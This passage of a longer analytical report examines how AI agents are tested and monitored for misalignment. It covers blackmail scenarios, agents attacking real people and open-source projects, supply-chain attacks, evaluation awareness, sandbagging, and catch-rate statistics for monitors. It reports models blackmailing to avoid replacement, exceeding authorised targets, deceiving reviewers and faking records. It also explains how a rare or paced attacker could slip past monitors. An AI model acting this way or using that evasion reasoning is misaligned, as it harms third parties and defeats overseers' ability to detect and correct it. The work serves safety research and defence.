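*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. It points out that researchers use "adaptive attacker" in two senses. Machine learning researchers usually mean an attacker that knows how the defence works, which the paper calls "defense-adaptive". Security researchers usually mean one that improves by repeatedly trying its attack on the target, which the paper calls "iterative-adaptive".

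A deployed model can easily be defense-adaptive. It may have learned about monitoring from published papers in its training data, or it may find the monitor's code in the repository where it works. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that it knows how the monitor works. Becoming iterative-adaptive is harder. The strongest iterative-adaptive attacks that He and colleagues used can take hundreds of attempts on a single task, and the attacker sees the result of each one.

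An attacker that has read about a defence but cannot test it can go badly wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool an examiner that OpenAI had never included. An attacker that could submit one calculated flag, see the score and try again would have discovered immediately that the examiner was absent. A threat model can therefore assume that a misaligned agent knows the defences in full but can try them only a limited number of times.

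### A blackmail scenario, repeated a hundred times

In 2025, Anthropic used its advantage as a tester to study what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action to protect itself or its goal. It tested 16 models from several developers. Each played Alex, an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. Alex learned from the emails that a new executive was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair.

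In the main version, Alex was also instructed to serve American interests, which the company no longer wanted to put first. Anthropic wrote the emails to make blackmail look like the only way out. In them, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and nobody could reach the rest of the board in time.

Anthropic ran this version 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80, and Llama 4 Maverick in none, although a small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%.

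The more useful results came from changing one thing at a time. When Anthropic removed the conflict over goals but kept the threat of replacement, Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86 runs, while GPT-4.1 stopped entirely. When Anthropic removed both, no model blackmailed anyone. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. Nobody can study a human insider this way; the FBI could not rerun 1999 to see whether Hanssen would have acted differently without his credit card debts.

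Anthropic had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. In He and colleagues' terms, the tester was the iterative-adaptive one. The 96% therefore partly measures how well Anthropic's search went, and is not an estimate of how often Opus 4 would blackmail a real employer. The comparison between companies is also unreliable, because Anthropic did not search for scenarios that would work especially well on its competitors' models. At the time, Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

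### An accidental test on real people

A year later, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) unintentionally involved people outside the simulation. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. It left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools, and it switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but OpenAI notes that they did not explain how agents could use the internet.

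In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 14% (95% confidence interval).

Even that range is too precise, because it assumes that each run was independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 it took part in. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for one of its 35, and the other five models for none of their 44. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the average would have been higher.

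In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A human reviewer refused the code.

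A human attacker could have tested the code in private, but not whether the maintainer would fall for the invented identities. The agent had to test both on the live target. It used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and AISI's security team noticed the Tor traffic on 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised action. The team stopped all the runs within an hour.

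AISI found that some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. Others broke the rules even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### Trying the same kind of attack in simulation

Once testers know about an incident, they can recreate its main features without putting anyone at risk. In September, AISI reported simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, and two earlier OpenAI models. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task. The model then proposed a supply chain attack, in which it would attack software outside the test that the real target would later install. Astra wrote malicious code,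 submitted harmless contributions to gain trust, and posted support from fake accounts until the reviewer in the simulation approved the code.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. As in July, AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers. When AISI rewrote the instructions to allow only the listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

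Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first could make Astra easier to control than its attack rate suggests, because the operator has a chance to refuse, but that chance is lost if the operator sends a canned reply like this one.

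The 29.2% counts only successful attacks, so it depends on how well a model deceives reviewers as well as how willing it is to attack. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models. The figure can't be compared directly with the 8% from July, because that test counted any unauthorised action, successful or not, and its human reviewer may have been harder to fool than the simulated one.

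OpenAI also reports results from a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so 0% of the time. Astra did far better in this test than in AISI's simulations, although both concern agents that exceed their instructions during security work. Differences in the instructions, the available targets and the scoring could all contribute to the gap.

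Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which alignment tests it had constructed after training. The timing matters because a model trained on situations much like the test may have learned only how to behave in those situations.

Repetition does not solve this problem, as He and colleagues found when they trained agents to resist prompt injection. They compared two automated attackers, each producing training examples for the same small model. One attacker succeeded 69% of the time during training and the other 33%. Yet the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks later worked 47.5% of the time on the model trained against the more successful attacker, compared with 27.5% on the model trained against the weaker one.

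He and colleagues think this is partly because the attackers kept rewording a few strategies that already worked. A developer can easily make the same mistake by running one scenario a thousand times. AISI acknowledges that testers also need to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and considers how to do this an open question. Even with the right scenario, testers still have to work out what a clean result implies for a model running at large scale.

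### When the model recognises the test

The most important objection to all these tests is that they are informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model with evaluation awareness recognises, or at least writes, that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than usual, the tests make it look safer than it is.

Anthropic looked for this effect in its blackmail scenario by telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asking it to work out which before acting. The table shows the results of 500 runs, with counts calculated from the percentages Anthropic published.

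| What Opus 4 concluded in its reasoning | Runs | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario was real | 107 | 59 (55.1%) |
| It was an evaluation | 324 | 21 (6.5%) |
| No conclusion | 69 | Not given |

Opus 4 may have behaved better when it thought it was in a test, which would mean that tests underestimate how badly it would behave at work. But Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The runs were also grouped by what the model concluded, not by how realistic Anthropic made the scenario, so something else in the model's early reasoning could have led to both the conclusion that the scenario was real and the blackmail.

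Just raising the question seems to have had a large effect. Even if every undecided run ended in blackmail, the overall rate would be only 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice in the two versions that threatened Opus 4 with replacement. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a situation is real unless something prompts them to question it. If so, evaluation awareness may have distorted the original rates less than the table implies, at least for models of that generation.

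In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published more direct evidence. After they trained OpenAI models not to break rules covertly, the rate of covert behaviour in tests fell sharply. But the models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and experiments indicated that this awareness reduced the behaviour. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

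The problem had become harder by the time Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that, because Astra recognised tests more often, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. Astra's chain of thought was also much less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and the model had some control over what it wrote there. Anthropic's method with Opus 4 depends on the model writing down whether it thinks it is in a test, so a model that decides this without writing it down would end up in the wrong row of the table.

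OpenAI conceded that it would probably not catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly, that is, to hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly. This admission is not evidence that Astra did so.

Test environments contain plenty of clues. AISI's *Blog* describes an April 2026 experiment in which the institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings may not need unusual intelligence to guess that a conveniently placed file of embarrassing emails is part of a test.

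Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In a hacking exercise, a model may attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results, and Astra sometimes justified its attacks by arguing they were harmless. The Mythos 5 break-in that Anthropic investigated shows why this kind of reasoning is dangerous, because the model treated real computers as simulated ones. Evaluation awareness may therefore make a blackmail test look too reassuring and a hacking test look too alarming, so no single correction would make both results good estimates of how a model behaves in deployment.

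The model's uncertainty gives the operator some protection. A misaligned model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will also behave well during real work that looks like a test. This protection weakens as the model gets better at telling tests from real work. Developers can make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real tasks and removing obvious clues, but they can confirm that this worked only if the model's reasoning or internal activity reveals what it has noticed.

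### Practice kept in the weights

Training is a large exception to the claim that a model cannot rehearse. A developer may teach a model to find and exploit software weaknesses by giving it many exercises and rewarding successful attempts. Later copies have the skill in their weights, although they do not remember the exercises.

The automated attackers that He and colleagues used learn by repeatedly attacking another model, then write attacks for tasks they have not seen before. An attacker can start with the same weights as its target, so in effect the model practises against a copy of itself. The defender runs this training in a sandbox and uses the results to strengthen the target, so it sees every attempt, unlike a company whose attacker practises in private. On one benchmark, the iterative attacks succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time against agents that He and colleagues trained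 with their own method.

General skill also reduces the need for rehearsal. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. An agent that good may succeed on its first attempt against ordinary software, but it still wouldn't know how a particular company's monitor responds or how quickly the staff there read their alerts.

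A developer could accidentally teach a model how to evade its monitor. Suppose the developer trains the model with the same monitor that it uses in deployment, and penalises the model every time the monitor raises an alarm. The model may learn not to misbehave, or it may learn which kinds of misbehaviour the monitor misses, because each penalty gives it feedback that a deployed agent normally lacks. Keeping at least one monitor out of training would preserve a defence that the model has never practised against.

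### Experiments during the attack

An agent can also practise during a single run if nobody reacts to its failures. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which two versions of Astra broke into a simulated company network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with the older GPT-6 Astra.

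This is iterative-adaptive behaviour against working defences. But the network had no security team and no AI system responding to incidents, so the agent lost only time and computing when an experiment failed. A fault in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the result did not show a model could evade a capable security team. Automatic protection that blocks an attack but lets the agent continue may give it something to practise against, so someone has to treat the blocked attempt as a reason to stop the run.

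Organisations also use models to test their own defences. In July 2026, AISI engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. This work helps the defender fix problems before an attacker finds them, but it also means that some agents have permission to do the kind of probing that would otherwise reveal a misaligned agent. An operator can limit the risk by fixing the problems these agents find and keeping their reports where other agents can't read them.

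The agents that attacked Hugging Face practised by having some of them take risks for the rest. In what Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking experiments", several agents volunteered to disable the programs they were supposed to attack, to see whether easier versions would load instead. If no easier version loaded, the volunteer could not get its original program back and would almost certainly fail its task.

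The successor to PHASEONE10841 often assigned a long-running agent to find others with little computing budget left and persuade them to take such risks. These recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. One argued that the agent it was recruiting had already seen its flag and so had no score left to lose, while the experiment could save hundreds of others. Agents working on altering transcripts took similar risks, and some seem to have crashed their machines or lost the ability to use their tools. When a method finally worked, the agents that developed it advised another to try it on harmless text before using it on a flag.

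## Low attack rates: what detection figures do and do not show

Even a test that recreates the right situation can miss an attack that the model attempts only once in a million runs. Developers typically test a model in hundreds or thousands of runs, while its users may start millions a day. A model trying to stay unnoticed at that scale would have to attack far less often than the rates testers have measured so far, such as the 10 runs in 122 in AISI's accidental experiment.

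The number of attacks a model gets away with depends mostly on the catch rate, which is the chance that the operator notices a given attack. How long the model lasts depends on both the catch rate and how often it attacks, so a model that attacks rarely can last longer without getting away with many more attacks.

### Nineteen attacks before the first catch

Suppose an operator runs a model n times. In each run, the model attempts an attack with probability p, and the operator notices an attempted attack with probability d. The chance that a run contains an attack and the operator notices it is pd. If the runs are independent, the chance that the operator notices no attacks in all n runs is (1 − pd)ⁿ.

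If a model runs a million times a day, attacks in one run in a million, and the operator catches 5% of attacks, the chance that the operator has caught nothing is about 37% after 20 days and 5% after 60 days. If the model attacked a tenth as often, it would take 200 and 600 days to reach the same probabilities.

The model would also make a tenth as many attacks a day, so on average it would run longer before being caught but get no more attacks through. If the operator notices each attack with probability d, the first catch comes on average at attack number 1/d, after 1/d − 1, or (1 − d)/d, attacks have got through. The attack rate doesn't affect this average, because it counts only attacks and not the runs in which the model behaves well. At a catch rate of 5%, an average of 19 attacks get through before the first catch, whether the model makes them in a day or over several years.

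| Catch rate | Average attacks that get through before the first catch | Average time to the first catch at one attack a day | The same at 100 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 100 days | 1 day |
| 5% | 19 | 20 days | 5 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 2 days | 29 minutes |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1 day | 15 minutes |

These are averages, and individual outcomes vary widely. At a 5% catch rate, the operator catches the first attack one time in twenty, but about one time in ten, at least 45 attacks get through before the operator catches one. An attacker that wanted a 90% chance of never getting caught could make only two attacks (0.95² is about 90%), however long it waited between them.

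Even a weak monitor is therefore useful against a model that needs many successes, such as one that slowly spoils a research project by altering hundreds of results. It is much less useful when one success is enough. For example, a monitor that catches 5% of attempts has a 95% chance of missing a model's single attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server.

The catch rate also depends on how people respond to alarms. If a monitor flags half of all attacks but staff recognise only one in ten of those flags as real, the catch rate is 5%. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would not count as a catch in this calculation, because the test continued.

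### When the attack rate does matter

A low attack rate best helps a model avoid detection when the number of test runs is limited. Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and see no attacks. If the model's true attack rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none would be about 5% (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. At a million runs a day, a rate just under that would still allow almost 300 attacks a day.

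In general, the upper limit on the attack rate is about three divided by the number of clean runs. To lower the limit to one attack a day, the testers would need three million clean runs. To lower it to one a year, they would need more than a billion. These figures hold only if the testers notice every attack and the model behaves the same in tests as at work. If the testers would notice only half the attacks, the limit doubles to about 600 a day.

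None of this is evidence that the model attacks at all. A test of 10,000 runs with no attacks is good evidence that the model doesn't attack as often as once in a hundred runs. But it is almost no evidence against a rate of one in a million, because a model that attacked that rarely would pass the test 99% of the time.

A low attack rate also makes attacks harder to detect from total alarm counts. Suppose a monitor normally raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the false alarms are independent, the daily count will have a standard deviation of about 32, so James P. Anderson Co.'s limit of 2.58 standard deviations would be about 82 extra alarms. A model that attacked 100 times a day would usually exceed that limit if the monitor flagged most of its attacks, but one that attacked once a day would barely change the count. Adding up the daily counts would help the defender very little, since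 one extra alarm a day would take about twenty years to exceed 2.58 standard deviations of the total.

Timing also matters if the catch rate changes. A model would do better to wait if it expected its operator to weaken the monitoring next month, but operators usually improve their monitors. They can also run a new monitor on old transcripts, as Anthropic did when it found a break-in from January. An operator may therefore discover in autumn an attack it missed in spring, so patience is less valuable to a model than to a human intruder who leaves few records.

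The formula also holds only if the operator stops the model at the first catch. If the operator takes a day to respond, a model that makes 100 attacks a day gets about 95 more past a monitor with a 5% catch rate, for a total of about 114. A model that makes one attack a day gets only about one more. Slow responses therefore favour an attacker that acts quickly, whereas the SolarWinds intruders benefited from patience.

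### A thousand false alarms for each real one

When attacks are rare, a detector can catch most of them and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model runs a million times a day and attacks in one of those runs. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, or roughly 1,000 for each real one.

If f is the share of harmless runs that the detector flags, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), which in this example is less than one in a thousand. Someone who knows only that the detector catches 95% of attacks could easily assume that most alarms are real. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy because it ignores the base rate, which is how common attacks are among everything the detector examines.

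Axelsson (1999) applied this argument to software that monitors computer systems for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the main limit on such software, contrary to earlier belief. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he wrote that the required false alarm rate may be unattainably low in some cases.

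The example of a million runs illustrates his point. If the detector caught every attack instead of 95%, staff would still see 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If it still caught 95% but wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless runs instead of 0.1%, they would see about 105 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in a million.

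How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the operator responds. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in monitoring human users, which is that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that delay the response. Waiting makes sense with a person who will still be using the system next week, since his later actions may show whether the alarm was real. An AI agent may finish its run within the hour, and the next copy may do nothing suspicious, so waiting may not settle the question.

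However, stopping a copy is much less disruptive than suspending a person. An employer couldn't suspend one employee in every thousand each day on such weak evidence, but an operator can stop one run in every thousand and restart the task with a new copy. This takes some time and computing but doesn't involve accusing anyone. It may prevent an attack, but it doesn't show that the model is misaligned. If staff treat all 1,001 stopped runs as probable false alarms, the model can attempt another attack the next day.

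Finding the real attack takes more work. At the 30 minutes per alarm that OpenAI's new rule allows, checking 1,000 alarms a day would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rule covers only the most severe alerts, which presumably keeps the number manageable. It would not cover an attack that the software ranks as less severe.

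A second detector could also check the runs that the first one flags. If it had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about one a day and still catch 90% of attacks. Roughly half the remaining alarms would be real. If the second detector tended to flag the same harmless runs as the first, it would remove far fewer of the false alarms.

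### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A billion test runs would be impractical for most developers, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. If a researcher asks the question 1,000 times and gets three harmful answers, the researcher learns that the question has roughly a 0.3% chance of producing one. The paper calls this chance the question's elicitation probability.

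Some questions have much higher elicitation probabilities than others. A tester can estimate the highest probability among 100,000 questions by comparing the highest among 100 with the highest among 1,000. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, gives reason to expect the top scores to rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of questions.

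For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Multiplying the number of questions by ten has reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern holds, the exponent will fall to about 2.7 with 10,000 questions and 1.8 with 100,000. The most dangerous of the 100,000 questions would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, even though the testers might never have seen one.

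To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared these with results from much larger samples. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because they could calculate it without generating thousands of replies.

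When the researchers used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for this kind of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider set of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close. The average error across this wider set, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, instead of just the highest, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they might lead a developer to release a model.

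The paper also covers behaviour closer to that of a misaligned agent. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an answer were wrong by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points on questions where none of the instructions in the small sample had made the bad answer more likely than not. The researchers caution that a model's choices in a quiz may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

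Small risks can add up even if no single question is especially dangerous. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that question i gets a harmful answer. If all the probabilities are equal, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same as the earlier formula for the chance of at least one catch with a perfect monitor.

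The forecasts covered at most a thousand times the size of the test, but a year at a million runs a day is 36,500 times the size of a 10,000-run test. The small and large samples also came from the same set of questions, whereas people may use a released model in ways nobody tested.

A more serious problem for a threat model is that the method relies on a gradual rise in risk. A model that occasionally gives a bad answer by chance should show such a rise, but one that attacks only when it finds a real signing key might not, because its probability of attacking would be close to zero in every test without a key and close to one when it found one. The method can forecast how often a model will give bad answers by chance, but it cannot predict a deliberate plan that depends on something missing from the test.

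### Later methods for estimating rare behaviour

Researchers have since found ways to study rarer events with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses an unsafe version of a model, made by altering the model's internal activity as it writes. This version gives harmful answers more often, so a small sample contains enough of them to study. The researchers then correct for how much more likely each answer was in the unsafe version. For example, an answer that is 1,000 times as likely there counts as a thousandth of an answer from the original model.

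With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. But each estimate applies to only one question, so the testers still have to think of the right question.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of extreme responses without access to a model's internal workings. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, searches for similar prompts with responses at least as extreme, and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, those that pass four stages represent an event with a probability of one in 10,000 (0.1⁴). The researchers tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,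 and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate.

Eshra and colleagues were looking for very long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. Such answers suit the method well because length varies by degree, so each stage can build on the last. Sabotage may not have such intermediate steps, particularly if the model is trying to look harmless until it acts. The researchers also stress that their figures do not estimate how often something happens in real use, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution. They note that OpenAI has a method that imitates real use but becomes imprecise when events are sufficiently rare.

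### Pacing without a count

A human attacker can decide to steal one file a month and stop after the tenth, or pause for years, as Hanssen did. A copy of a model without memory has no record of whether other copies have attacked ten times or not at all.

Each copy of a deployed model can only decide how likely it is to attack in its own run. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that leading models can take an action at a set low rate when asked to, but only under certain conditions. Even if every copy kept to its rate, the number of attacks would vary by chance. If the rate produced an average of one attack a year across all copies, there would be a 37% chance of no attack in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more.

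To choose that rate, a copy would also need to know how many other copies were running, which operators rarely have a reason to tell it. If each copy assumed 100,000 runs a day and the true number was a million, the model would attack ten times as often as it intended.

The lack of a count also causes trouble after an attack. If one copy has already stolen what the model wanted, later copies may take the same risk for nothing. They also don't know to stop if the operator has noticed something and is quietly watching for more.

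Shared notes could solve much of this problem, and the July agents showed that copies can create them. But a note such as "eight attacks so far" would also be excellent evidence for an investigator. Copies could instead infer what others had done from ordinary records, such as changes to a program's code, but they probably wouldn't get an exact count that way.

### What one catch costs the other copies

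Copies of a model share the same weights, so a deliberate attack by one copy is evidence about what all the others might do. An operator that catches one attacking can withdraw them all, including those that have never misbehaved. Each copy that attacks therefore risks getting every other copy withdrawn, and it cannot consult them beforehand. By contrast, when the FBI arrested Robert Hanssen for spying, it did not have to suspect everyone who had joined the bureau in the same year.

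How much an attacker would have to fear this depends on what operators do after they catch one. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented example, and the company treated its two models very differently.

OpenAI withdrew the internal research model completely. By 25 July it had also stopped all training and use of models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) announced three days later that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. It also told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not use the model.

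OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's new flagship on 9 July, two days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Copies of Sol played a smaller part in the attack, but OpenAI's report of 26 August says that one ran code on a Hugging Face production server and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The same report still describes GPT-5.6 as commercially available.

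OpenAI had reasonable grounds for treating the models differently. The research model was responsible for most of the attack, and Sol had safeguards in OpenAI's products that were missing in the test. The number of people affected may also have played a part, although OpenAI does not give it as a reason. Only a small number of staff used the research model, whereas withdrawing Sol would have affected customers around the world.

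Some of the consequences fell on models that had not attacked anyone. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned training run. However, in September it released GPT-6 Astra, which is from the same family as the model behind the agents that regained administrator access to the package store on 19 July. OpenAI describes the two as distinct models whose later training differed. Catching one model can therefore affect models with different weights, but the developer decides how far the consequences extend.

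One case does not establish a pattern, but it suggests that the models with the most copies running, which could do the most damage, are also the hardest to withdraw. A threat model should not rely on an operator shutting down its main product after one bad run, particularly if a developer could plausibly blame the test conditions or promise a better safeguard.

If the operator acts only after k catches, an average of k(1 − d)/d attacks get through first, where d is the fraction of attacks caught. OpenAI had three warnings before the alert that led it to stop the tests for good. If an operator with a 5% catch rate needed four catches before it acted, an average of 76 attacks would get through, compared with 19 if it acted after the first.

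### When attacks are not independent

All these formulas assume that the operator has the same chance of noticing each attack, regardless of whether it noticed the others. This is doubtful for copies of a model, because they may choose the same method, and a monitor that misses the method once may miss it every time.

In the most extreme case, a 5% catch rate could mean that a monitor always catches 5% of methods and never catches the rest. If all copies of the model used the same randomly chosen method, there would be a 5% chance that the monitor caught the first attack and a 95% chance that it caught none, even after 1,000 attacks. If each attack instead had an independent 5% chance of being caught, the monitor would almost certainly catch at least one of the 1,000.

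Smaller differences in catch rate also matter. Suppose a monitor catches 2% of attacks that use one method and 8% of those that use another, and the copies all settle on the same method, with either equally likely. The average catch rate is still 5%, but the average number of attacks that get through before the first catch is about 30 (halfway between 49 and 11.5) instead of 19. Whenever the catch rate differs between methods and the copies all use the same one, the formula based on the average catch rate underestimates how many attacks will get through on average.

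Detection was uneven in the July investigation. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for faked records of commands, and it found 96 agents that had made them. The investigators later noticed several agents it had missed, including PHASEONE10841. They think it missed them mainly because the faking was often complicated and happened in the background. If so, running the same search again would probably miss many of the same cases.

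Attacks can also come in bursts. Most of the agents on the July message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, many of them soon after it began, so their decisions were hardly independent draws at a fixed rate. Bursts can make a test much less informative. Suppose a model makes one attack per 10,000 runs on average. If the attacks occur independently, a test of 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of including at least one. If they come in bursts of 700, with one burst in every seven million runs, the test has only about a one in 700 chance of coinciding with a burst. That chance may be zero if a burst requires something the test lacks, such as a message board.

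A burst is easier to notice once it starts, because any of the 700 attacks could be caught. But most of them may already be under way by the time one is. In the formula, the operator stops everything after about 20 attacks, whereas a real operator may get the first alarm after hundreds of agents have already gained access.

Shared methods help the defender in one way. After the first catch, investigators can search the stored transcripts of every other copy for the same trick. If each copy had invented its own trick, investigators would learn much less about the others from catching one.

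Operators can also reduce the risk of a shared blind spot by using controls that fail for different reasons. OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security objective, so that an attacker would have to get past all of them at once. If two independent monitors each catch half of all attacks, together they catch 75% on average, but if both miss the same half, the second monitor adds nothing. An operator can estimate how much the monitors' misses overlap by staging a varied set of attacks and counting how many get past both.

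## Insider-risk programmes applied to AI models

Governments and large companies already run insider-risk programmes to deal with attackers who have legitimate access. These programmes usually combine background checks, monitoring of computer use, limits on what each person can reach, and rules that require two people to approve a dangerous action. Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, the organisations behind Pistillo and colleagues' memorandum, want the US government to extend these programmes to AI models. In its risk reports, Anthropic instead uses evidence about a particular model's abilities and behaviour to estimate how much harm the model might do.

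### A definition with two parts

The US National Insider Threat Task Force defines insider threat as the danger that an insider will use "her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. Pistillo and colleagues reduce this and several similar definitions to two elements: authorised access to something valuable (such as data, equipment, a network or staff) and actions that can damage national security, whether intentional or not.

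AI models increasingly have the kind of access that human insiders have. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the US Department of War runs models on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff create there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Official definitions also count a "special understanding" of an organisation as access, and a model could gain this by reading internal files or scanning networks for weaknesses.

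The memorandum relies on both misaligned behaviour in tests and ordinary mistakes for the second element. An agent that copied classified text into the wrong document would cause what officials call a "spill", even if it was trying to help. The argument for treating models as insiders therefore doesn't depend on how often they turn against their operators.

The obstacle to applying insider-risk programmes to AI models is that the official rules are worded for people. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a 2017 US defence law and a Department of Defense instruction refer to "a person", and that the rules for contractors refer to "personnel". They argue that this gap may make a model a greater risk than an employee, because programmes to detect and stop the employee are already running.

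The gap may be smaller in practice. An agency's network monitoring can record what an agent does however the insider policy classifies it, particularly if the agent uses an employee's login. But investigators could then wrongly suspect the employee whose name is on the record, and it may be no one's job to decide when to revoke the agent's access.

Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports on a survey of 600 heads of information security, 78% of whom include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Companies that had experienced insider incidents attributed an average of 28% of them to AI or other autonomous systems and 29% to deliberate abuse by staff. Trellix, the security company that ran the survey, has a commercial interest in the results, and the percentages don't measure how serious the incidents were. Changing the definition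 is also easier than acting on it, and 52% of the companies still had no insider-risk strategy in operation.

### Equal coverage, different measures

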